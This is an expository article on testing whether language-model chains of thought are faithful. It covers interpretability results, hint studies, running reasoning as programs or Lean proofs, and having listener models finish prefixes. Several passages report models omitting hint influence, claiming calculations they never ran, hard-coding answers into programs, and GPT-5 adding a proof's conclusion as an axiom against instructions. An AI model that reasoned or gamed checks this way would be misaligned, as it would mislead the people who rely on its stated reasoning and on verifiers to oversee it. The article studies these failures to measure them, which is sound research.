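# Checking whether a model's reasoning is faithful: running it as a program or having another language model finish it

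## What it means for reasoning to be faithful, and to be executed

A chain of thought, or chain, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before it gives an answer. The model has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a chain as it writes any other text, one word or part of a word at a time. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models wrote their own steps and solved more problems when a few worked examples came before each question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains routinely.

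A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model got to its answer, and people use it as one. Wei and colleagues called it "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They had some evidence that the steps matter. When LaMDA had to give its answer before its steps, it did about as well as with no steps at all, and replacing the steps with a row of dots did not help either. These results are averages over many problems, so they don't show whether any particular chain describes how the model reached its answer.

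### How the text and the process come apart

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the activity inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest this happened because the model learned to describe arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

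Claude gave that description after the answer, so it is not strictly a chain. The researchers found the same gap in actual chains. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. But when a problem needed the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, and they found no sign of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Still, as Anthropic has noted elsewhere, there is no specific reason why a reported chain must match the true process.

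In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) prompt a model to avoid two failures of faithfulness. Its chain of thought can include something that was not part of its real reasoning, like the cosine calculation, or leave out something that mattered.

Omissions are easier to count, because a researcher can plant an influence on the answer and check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted cues about a user's preferences, such as political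 leanings. All 15 models they tested recorded the decision to follow the cue less often when it came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message. The researchers note that this measures whether a chain reports a decision, not whether the answer depends on the chain.

Outside such experiments the true cause is usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against it directly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead edit prompts and count how the answers change. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it did so in 1 of 30, so the names were causing the error. The same procedure found unfaithful chains of thought in reasoning models even when the prompt contained no planted hint. However, it takes many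 samples per question, and it shows which parts of the prompt mattered but not what the model computed.

### Faithful, correct, plausible

The usual definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg had other kinds of explanation in mind, such as heat-maps over the words of an input, but *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to chains of thought. A chain is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the process that produced the model's answer, whether or not that answer is true.

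Faithfulness is therefore separate from correctness. If a computer runs a program that contains a wrong number, the output is wrong, but the program is still an exact account of where the output came from. With the sum of 36 and 59, the answer was right but the account of it was wrong. Unfaithfulness is occasionally visible in the text. Lyu and colleagues reproduce a chain for a school mathematics problem that ends in the answer 0, although 0 appears nowhere in the steps. A faulty step before a right answer doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful, because a model that follows the step can still land on the right number. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found two that had got there by coincidence, and those two may well have been faithful.

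A chain's faithfulness also does not predict well whether its answer is right. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) score a chain as more unfaithful the more its later steps depend on earlier text beyond what their logic requires. On mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts, this score was only weakly or inconsistently associated with whether the answer was right.

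Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but does not reflect how the model made the prediction, the judge may give it undeserved legal weight. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would be grading plausibility instead. They also say that a test should not rely on the right answers, because an explanation of a mistake can be as faithful as an explanation of a success. They warn against trusting a method merely because its designers call it interpretable by design. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict yes-or-no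 standard.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Testers can't observe the process that produced a model's answer, so they must check for properties that a faithful chain of reasoning should have. A chain is *sufficient* if it contains enough for a person or machine to reach the answer by following it. It is *necessary* if the model would not have reached its answer without it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines these ideas more exactly, using P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. Sufficiency means that the entropy H(A | C) is low, so someone who knows the chain has little uncertainty about the answer. Necessity means that A depends causally on C, so changing the chain changes the answer. The paper adds a requirement called completeness, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, which means that the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer to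 someone who already knows the chain. A hint that changes the answer but never appears in the chain violates completeness.

Sufficiency and necessity are logically independent. A chain can lay out a full route to an answer that the model in fact took straight from the prompt. The two properties also need different tests. Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency with an outside model, because using the model that wrote the chain would be circular. To test necessity, someone has to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes, because reading more transcripts can't show whether the answer depended on the chain.

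In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained very small models on arithmetic modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write the single step 18 − 19 and then answer 96. It could compute that answer from its written step, or ignore the step and use the original expression, and the printed text would be identical. To tell which it did, someone has to change the step. If the 18 becomes 30, a model that uses its step answers 11, while a model that ignores it still answers 96. Wang and colleagues found that models learned to use the step when the training data contained few errors, and to skip it once errors in the written steps passed a threshold.

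*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency and necessity differently, as probabilities. Sufficiency is the chance that supplying the chain would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. Necessity is the chance that corrupting one step, and regenerating everything after it, would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Both definitions refer to the correct answer, so they suit pruning useless steps but are of little use for studying a chain that leads to a mistake.

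*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests single sentences of a model's reasoning. Low sufficiency is better in this test, because if one sentence is enough to reach the answer, the others seem unnecessary. On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, removing a sentence changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88.3% of the time, and a sentence on its own recovered the answer 1.6% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.1% and 98.2%. High sufficiency is better for a whole chain of reasoning, because a chain that doesn't contain enough to reach the answer can't fully explain it.

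### Carrying a chain to an answer

The *executor* is whatever carries a chain of reasoning through to an answer. Ordinarily it is the *speaker*, the model that wrote the chain. The speaker produces the steps and the answer as one continuous string, and Lyu and colleagues point out that nothing in this arrangement forces the answer to follow from the steps. The speaker also has access to the question and may have arrived at an answer before writing anything. A tester can instead use a different executor, either an interpreter, which is the software that runs a program, or a *listener*, which is a language model that receives part of the speaker's chain and finishes it.

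Take a shop that has 3 boxes of 12 pens, sells 15 pens and buys 8 more. How many pens does it have now? The chain runs 36, then 21, then 29. In the programming language Python it takes three lines:

```python
pens = 3 * 12
pens = pens - 15
pens = pens + 8
```

After the first line, `pens` holds 36, after the second 21, and after the third 29. The program contains only the operations, not these results. The interpreter runs it without receiving the question or needing to judge what a line means, and it ends on 29 every time. Lyu and colleagues base their method on this division of labor, in which a language model writes the program and a deterministic solver runs it.

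In English, a tester can cut the chain after its first step and keep only the beginning, the *prefix*:

> Three boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens.

The listener receives the question and this sentence. It has to work out that a subtraction and an addition remain, and carry them out. If its answer is 29, it matches the speaker's.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, use "soft execution" to mean having another language model finish the reasoning. A footnote explains that "soft" distinguishes this from programmatic execution, citing Lyu and colleagues as an example. The paper later calls the programmatic kind "hard execution". Its method, REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners), trains a speaker by rewarding it when listeners arrive at its answer.

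They also redefine faithfulness as a multi-party property. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, if it leads a listener who hasn't seen the speaker's answer to the same conclusion. This is close to sufficiency but quite different from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns the process inside one model and involves no listener. For example, any competent listener who follows Claude's description of carrying the 1 will get 95, but the description is still wrong about how Claude reached the answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues hypothesize that chains others can follow also tend to be more faithful, and they test this with separate measures.

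Both checks pass on the pen problem and give the same number, 29, but they show different things about whether the reasoning was sufficient and necessary. When Python outputs 29, the three lines were sufficient for that output, and necessary because it had no other source. The model that wrote them might still have known the answer beforehand. When a listener answers 29, the question and the prefix together were enough for that listener, though perhaps the question alone would have been enough. The match does not test whether the speaker needed its chain of reasoning, because nobody has altered that chain.

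## Running the reasoning as a program

The three lines of Python for the pen problem are a small example of the method that Lyu and colleagues call Faithful Chain-of-Thought. In the first stage, translation, the language model writes the program. In the second, problem solving, a deterministic solver runs it, so the same program always gives the same output. That output is the answer, and the model cannot change it.

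### From question to answer

Lyu and colleagues show the model six to ten worked examples, depending on the task, and then the new question. The chain in each example mixes English comments with lines of code. The comments break the question into smaller ones. For math problems they also list which earlier subquestions each one depends on, and which words of the question or outside facts support it. In this format, a chain for the pen problem could look like this:

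```python
# 1. How many pens are there at first? (independent, support: ["3 boxes of 12 pens"])
pens_first = 3 * 12
# 2. How many are left after the sale? (depends on 1, support: ["sells 15 pens"])
pens_left = pens_first - 15
# 3. How many are there now? (depends on 2, support: ["buys 8 more"])
answer = pens_left + 8
```

Python skips every line that starts with `#` and runs the other three as before.

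The method also handles questions that involve no arithmetic, if there is a suitable language and solver. One of the test sets, CLUTRR, asks about family relationships in short stories. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent turns up soon afterwards. How is Vincent related to Gabrielle? Without its comments, the chain is:

```
relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son
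relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter
relation(Vincent, Gabrielle) = relation(Vincent, Dorothy) @ relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle)
```

The `@` sign combines two relationships. The solver has a list of rules for this, including `son @ daughter = grandson`, because the son of someone's daughter is their grandson. Here it applies that rule and returns "grandson". In longer stories it keeps applying the rules until one relationship remains. The model only has to identify who is whose son or daughter.

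How much of the reasoning the solver does varies a lot between tasks. For requests to a kitchen robot, the model writes a goal in a planning language called PDDL, for instance that the user should have a snack that isn't sweet, and a planner finds the actions that achieve it. For two other kinds of question, the model does nearly all the reasoning before the program runs. To judge whether "Sam Darnold passed the puck" is plausible, the model writes that Darnold's sport is football and that the phrase belongs to hockey, and Python only checks whether the two words are the same. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies the pear's density from memory in a program written in Datalog, a language of facts and rules, and the solver compares that density with water's.

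### What the method guarantees

In the paper's notation, a chain C consists of natural-language comments, C_NL, and lines in a symbolic language, C_SL. A solver runs C_SL to produce the answer A. The symbolic lines therefore explain completely and exactly how the solver got from the program to the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

This guarantee does not cover the comments, because the solver never runs them. It also does not cover the translation stage, which Lyu and colleagues describe as still opaque, since nothing shows how the model got from the question to the program. The method fully meets Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness if the process behind the answer starts with the finished program, but if it starts with the question, the translation half of the process is still hidden.

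Program of Thoughts, by Chen and colleagues, and Program-Aided Language Models (PAL), by Gao and colleagues, appeared at almost the same time and also have the model write Python that an interpreter runs. Lyu and colleagues say that those two groups mainly wanted higher accuracy, while their own goal was explanation, and that their structured comments make the chain easier to follow for people who can't program. When they imitated both methods by leaving the comments out of their prompts, accuracy changed by less than two points on six of ten datasets. The guarantee is the same with or without comments, because it covers only the code.

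### Results with Codex

The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code that the company withdrew in March 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 63.3% with ordinary chains to 72.3% with programs. It also rose on the family puzzles, from 48.5% to 58.9%, but fell from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

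To find out why, Lyu and colleagues examined 70 StrategyQA questions that Codex got right with an ordinary chain and wrong with a program. In 29% of them the Datalog had syntax errors, probably because Codex's training data contained little Datalog. In another 24% the model kept generating subquestions without stopping. When the question was whether potatoes are native to Europe, it correctly placed them in the Andes, then generated a subquestion about which continent the Andes are in. Forty subquestions later it had gone past the Multiverse and was still generating more. The syntax errors, at least, are easy to detect, because the solver can't run a program that contains them.

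A wrong chain that produces the right answer is harder to notice. Lyu and colleagues took 100 chains with correct answers from each kind of task and had people judge the reasoning. The raters found 92% of the chains completely correct for mathematics, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA. The StrategyQA raters were crowd workers who knew the programming language Scala, because the recruitment site had no category for Datalog, and they agreed with each other less than the raters of any other task.

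The researchers then rechecked the chains that raters had rejected in the three lowest-scoring datasets. On the family puzzles, every rejection was mistaken, because of known ambiguities in the stories. On a set of questions about dates, 41.7% of the rejections were mistaken, and on StrategyQA only 8.3% were, so most of the rejected StrategyQA chains really were flawed. One of them correctly concluded that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but claimed along the way that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Because StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, a faulty chain will often reach the right one. The raters were judging whether the reasoning was sound, not whether it was faithful. Lyu and colleagues point out that the Karachi answer was still faithful to its chain, where readers can see the false claim.

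### Programs that misstate the question

A program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. In one GSM8K problem, Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts, and the task is to find the difference between the two weights after five weeks. Codex computed a loss of 6.25 pounds and a gain of 8.75 pounds, then subtracted one from the other to get 2.5. It should have added them to get 15, because the changes go in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues inspected 100 GSM8K errors and attributed 12 to misreadings of this kind and another 49 to wrong subquestions. On the family puzzles, the most common error was writing a relationship backwards, such as "mother" for "daughter". The solver can't detect this because it has no access to the story.

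*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In Logic-LM, a language model translates a logic problem into one of four formal notations, each with its own solver. If five books stand on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one, the model writes `blue_book > yellow_book`, and the solver looks for an order that satisfies this and the other constraints. Either fixed rules or another language model then turns the solver's output into an ordinary answer. Using a language model here adds a second opaque step after the solver. Across five datasets, Logic-LM improved on ordinary chains by an average of 18.4%.

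Logic-LM can also repair translations that don't run. If the solver returns an error message, the model receives it and tries again. But if the model had written `blue_book < yellow_book`, the solver could have run without any error and returned the wrong order.

Translation was still a weak point in 2026. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, compared several methods on the same problems. With GPT-4o, Logic-LM scored 90.0% on the ProofWriter dataset, against 74.0% for ordinary chains, but only 88.5% on the PrOntoQA dataset, where ordinary chains scored 94.5%. Their own method gives each translated statement a weight, and if the statements contradict one another, the solver uses the consistent subset with the greatest total weight. This raised accuracy to 98.0% on ProofWriter and 100.0% on PrOntoQA. It also makes the explanation longer, because a reader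 has to know which statements the solver dropped. If the translation is too flawed, the method goes back to an ordinary chain, which leaves no program to explain the answer.

The same comparison includes VeriCoT, a 2025 method that works in the opposite direction. The model first writes a chain of reasoning in English, and a solver then checks it step by step. The check can show that a step follows from the premises as translated, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

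Some translation errors help the model by making a conclusion easier to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for these errors in 303 logic problems that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model had to turn the premises into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the conclusion or its opposite. When a model did both steps in one go, 87% to 99% of its Lean code passed the checker, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof. Forced proofs stayed rare even when the researchers told a model which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

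The researchers add that they will have missed some errors. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its chain of thought mentioned this reading, but the language model they used as a judge didn't catch it.

The researchers also tried separating the two jobs, so that the model had to finalize its translation before starting the proof. The errors then moved to the translation. In one example, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a link between Tokyo and those Games, but DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already the conclusion, which made the proof trivial. Comparing the code before and after the proof stage doesn't reveal this error, because it was already in the translation.

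### Comments that do not fit the code

A reader who can't program will rely on the English comments, but Lyu and colleagues didn't constrain how these relate to the code in their main experiments. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they enforced rules such as this one: if a comment said that a subquestion depended on certain earlier ones, the code had to use exactly those results. They estimate that 1.0% to 8.9% of the chains had broken this rule or a related one about the order of the subquestions. Enforcing all the rules lowered accuracy by up to 5.9 points.

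These rules only compare variable names, so in the pen problem, the line `pens_left = pens_first + 15` under the comment about the sale would obey all of them. In 24 of the 100 GSM8K errors that the researchers inspected, the subquestion was right but the code failed to answer it. Such mismatches between the English and the code seem to be much rarer when the answer is correct. In those cases, raters found faulty code in 2% of the mathematics chains and faulty English in 3%.

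Although the solver ignores the comments, they can affect which program the model writes. Removing them from the prompts cut Codex's accuracy on the family puzzles from 58.9% to 9.3% but hardly changed it on GSM8K. The comments on the family puzzles evidently helped the model translate the problem into a program, but the guarantee doesn't cover how they helped.

### Programs that repeat an answer the model already had

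Suppose a model works out the pen problem first and then writes this program:

```python
answer = 29
```

Python runs it and returns 29. The guarantee still holds because this line completely explains the output, but the explanation isn't useful. The program would pass a test that checks only whether programs run and give correct answers.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in three reasoning models, which write an ordinary chain before they write the program. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning a day of meetings in different places, solving logic grid puzzles and stacking blocks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 attempts the model did some of the solving in its chain anyway, and in 77% it worked out a complete answer there.

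Hard-coded answers were nevertheless rare. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 only printed an answer from the chain, and 40 of those came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one task in Python. Another 88 programs did some computing but had decisions from the chain built in, and 28 searched in a way that would lead to the answer in the chain. Altogether, about 9% of the programs drew on an answer the model had already worked out.

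Checking a program's output does not reveal whether the answer was hard-coded. When the answer in the chain was correct, all 26 hard-coded programs passed. When it was wrong, all 19 hard-coded programs failed, while 32% of the 84 programs that solved the problem afresh got it right. Hard-coding therefore removes the solver's main benefit, which is that it can correct the model's mistakes.

Programs that solved the problem independently gave the same answer as the chain in 88% of the cases where the two could be compared. Such a program computes its output and explains it, but the model had usually found the answer before writing the program, so the program may not describe how the model first got there. Agreement between the program and the chain is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Of the 84 independent programs just mentioned, 37 repeated the chain's wrong answer, perhaps because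 the model had misread the question in the same way both times.

This measurement has limits. Another language model, Gemma 4, sorted the programs into categories, although a person who checked 40 of its decisions agreed with 38. The study also required complete reasoning chains, and Amonkar and colleagues note that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini provide at most a summary of theirs. No study of this kind can detect an answer that a model reached without writing it down.

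Reading the code is not foolproof either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) has a separate category for solutions that contain a real computation but replace its result with a fixed value. Someone skimming the code would see the computation but might well miss the replacement.

A better approach is to keep the numbers from the model until it has written the program. The pen problem would then have N1 boxes of N2 pens, a sale of N3 pens and a purchase of N4, and the model would write:

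```python
answer = N1 * N2 - N3 + N4
```

The values become available only when Python runs the line, so the model can't have settled on 29 beforehand. Amonkar and colleagues tried this with two models on the two scheduling tasks. The models did 97% less solving in their chains, with no loss of accuracy. Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves cut the solving by only about a quarter. GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped hard-coding answers, but it kept writing programs that followed an order chosen in its chain.

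Placeholders only work when a problem's values can be separated from its structure. This is easy in the problems about pens and meetings. It's hard to see what to hide in the question about the pear, because a model can't supply the object's density if a placeholder replaces the word "pear".

In a proof language, a model can hard-code the answer by adding the conclusion as an axiom. When Kim and colleagues made models finalize their translation before starting the proof, GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to change them. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. Unlike DeepSeek-R1's error on the medals problem, this is easy to catch by comparing the axioms before and after the proof. GPT-5 did not always claim success. On the medals problem, it added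 the conclusion as an axiom and got a proof that Lean accepted, but still reported that the answer was uncertain.

### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematical proofs are now the most impressive programs of this kind. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a component called the kernel does it.

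Checking a proof resembles running a program, but the executor's role is different. Python runs the three lines about pens and produces a number that wasn't in them. With Lean, the model has to write down the theorem first, and Lean then accepts or rejects the theorem and its proof together. Acceptance shows that the proof is sufficient for the theorem.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on what such a check is worth, starts with the question of whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. In its example, a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This plausible-looking statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³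 = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, but not any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the easier theorem.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. Xena Project stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

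Just reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

The English description of a proof can also overstate what was proved, just as a comment can misdescribe a line of Python. After reading the Xena post, the people behind a small website checked their own 26 Lean files. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

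Occasionally the executor itself has a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also got past a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, an independently written kernel with a different bug. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, so anyone can check a proof with all of them. One of the new kernels has its own formal proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Such bugs are much less worrying than a misstated theorem, which every kernel would accept.

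Even a correct proof of the right theorem may differ from the argument that people read. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers by an internal model on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with a proof in Lean that the conjecture is false. Lean accepted the proof. The counterexample is a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but isn't smoothly equivalent to the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes two separate arguments. The lead paper distinguishes the spaces using an invariant from Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof instead involves counting objects called nonabelian monopoles. Lean checked that at least one such space exists, but not the lead paper's argument or the further claim that there are infinitely many. Specialists were only starting to examine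 the papers.

This settles the conjecture, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it, but it shows very little about how the model reasoned. The model may have tried either argument first, or reached both through failed attempts that appear in neither, and Lean would have accepted the same file in every case.

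## Having another language model finish the reasoning

Most chains of thought are in ordinary language, which no interpreter or solver can run. Soft execution instead uses another language model to derive an answer from them.

Sivakumaran and colleagues define the procedure this way. For a question x, the speaker writes a chain t and an answer a. The tester splits the chain into lines and keeps the first 25%, 50% and 75% of them, which gives three prefixes. Each listener receives the question and one prefix, but not the rest of the chain or the speaker's final answer. It writes the remaining steps itself and gives an answer a′. If a′ = a, the run is a match, whether or not a is correct. The score adds up the matches:

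```
r_match = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[a′ᵢⱼ = a]
```

Here a′ᵢⱼ is the answer that listener i gives after prefix j, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. REMUL uses this sum as a training reward. Dividing it by the number of runs gives the *match rate*.

### A worked example

A chain for the pen problem might have four lines:

1. Three boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens.
2. The shop sells 15, and 36 − 15 = 21.
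3. It buys 8 more, and 21 + 8 = 29.
4. The shop has 29 pens now.

The three cuts keep one, two and three lines. Suppose that three rather weak listeners each finish every prefix once:

| Lines given | Listener A | Listener B | Listener C | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (25%) | 29 | 21 | 59 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 (50%) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 (75%) | 29 | 29 | 29 | 3 of 3 |

Given only the first line, Listener B left out the purchase and Listener C added the 15 pens instead of subtracting them. Seven of the nine answers match the speaker's 29, so r_match is 7 and the match rate is 7/9, or 0.78.

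The total doesn't show which listeners matched at which cuts. Here B and C failed only at the first cut, so the second line supplied what they were missing. If Listener C had failed at both 25% and 50% and the others had always matched, the total would also be seven, but the problem would more likely be with Listener C. If two listeners had matched at first and then failed at 75%, the third line would have led them away from the speaker's answer, which can happen when a speaker tries out an idea and later drops it.

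The matches in the last row are weak evidence because the third line already contains 29, so the listeners could copy it even though they never saw the speaker's final answer. Without that row, the match rate is 4/6, or 0.67. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar effect on mathematics benchmarks. When models had to answer from part of their own chain, their accuracy rose with how often that part already stated the answer. To address this, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, had a separate model delete explicit answers from each chain before it was passed on.

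Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied the pattern across cuts in much more detail. They gave two small models longer and longer prefixes, adding three sentences at a time, and plotted how often the small models reached the correct answer. The average height of this curve shows how much a speaker's chains help overall. A second score shows whether the help comes gradually or in bursts. If h(x) is the share of first correct answers that occur at position x, and there are N positions, the score is

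```
−Σₓ h(x) log h(x) / log N
```

The evenness score is 0 if all first successes come at the same position and 1 if they are spread evenly across positions. In the table above, one listener first succeeds at 25% and two at 50%, which gives 0.58. The two scores can differ sharply. For example, OpenReasoning-32B ranked second of the study's 12 speakers for average help but last for evenness.

Roytburg and colleagues also checked for copied answers by scoring only the prefixes that came before the correct answer first appeared. The new ranking of speakers had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original one, so copying doesn't explain most of the differences between speakers, though it can still determine the result for a single chain.

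### Where to cut

Sivakumaran and colleagues cut the reasoning at line breaks, which mostly separate paragraphs. They also tried cutting by sentence, and speakers trained the two ways differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of four benchmarks. But these accuracies are averages after training. In a single chain of four long paragraphs, moving a cut by two sentences could add or remove the decisive step.

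Counting lines measures length rather than progress. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead chose where to cut the chain using the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word it writes, and the logarithm of that probability is close to zero for a predictable word and strongly negative for a surprising one. The researchers added up these logarithms and cut the chain where the sum reached 25%, 50% and 75% of its final value, so routine phrases hardly affected where the cuts fell.

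When Llama-3.1-8B finished chains by Gemma-3-4B on competition mathematics, it got 43.6% of the answers right after the first cut, 53.2% after the second and 63.8% after the third. It scored 47.8% with chains entirely of its own, so the shortest prefixes seem to have hurt its accuracy. *Broken Chains* (2026) also found that incomplete reasoning can be worse than none, and suggests that a cut can leave steps unresolved, such as a premise without its conclusion. Cutting between lines avoids half-finished sentences, but the second model may still receive an assumption that the first introduced only as something to test. A mismatch after an early cut may therefore be caused by the cut rather than the chain.

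*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a training method much like REMUL, except that it cuts the chain at one random point between 30% and 90% of its length. This keeps the speaker from adapting to fixed cutting points, for example by learning to put everything important just before the 25% mark. Fixed cuts don't cause this problem when the goal is only to measure finished chains, and they make the chains easier to compare.

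A few cuts per chain may be enough to compare speakers. When Roytburg and colleagues cut each chain every 20% of its length instead of every 2%, the rankings hardly changed. But they had about 84,000 chains, and judging a single chain is harder.

### Runs, temperature and instructions

Nine runs give only a rough estimate of one chain's match rate. If the true rate is 0.78 and the runs are independent, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.14. The runs are not independent, though, because every prefix starts with the same lines, and one odd sentence near the beginning can affect all nine. Training averages out much of this noise over many chains, but a tester judging a single chain should run each listener several times on each prefix. Lu and colleagues collected one completion per prefix and list this as a limitation of their study.

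Repeating a run is useful only if the listener's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, is above zero. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so it will normally finish the same prefix the same way each time. A prefix that only slightly favors the speaker's answer could then look decisive. At very high temperatures, listeners make random errors unrelated to the chain. Sivakumaran and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 for speakers, 0.9 for two of the listeners and 1.1 for the third. Match rates from tests with different temperatures aren't directly comparable.

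The wording of the request matters too. In REMUL, listeners are prompted to continue from the prefix. Pal and colleagues placed the other model's reasoning between the markers that normally enclose a model's own thinking. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) told the receiving model to answer "using the logic provided". This instruction probably makes agreement more likely, and if so, a match partly measures how well the listener follows instructions.

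### How to compare the answers

REMUL uses only multiple-choice questions, so the comparison is between two option letters. But lucky matches are common. With three options, a listener that guesses at random will match a third of the time.

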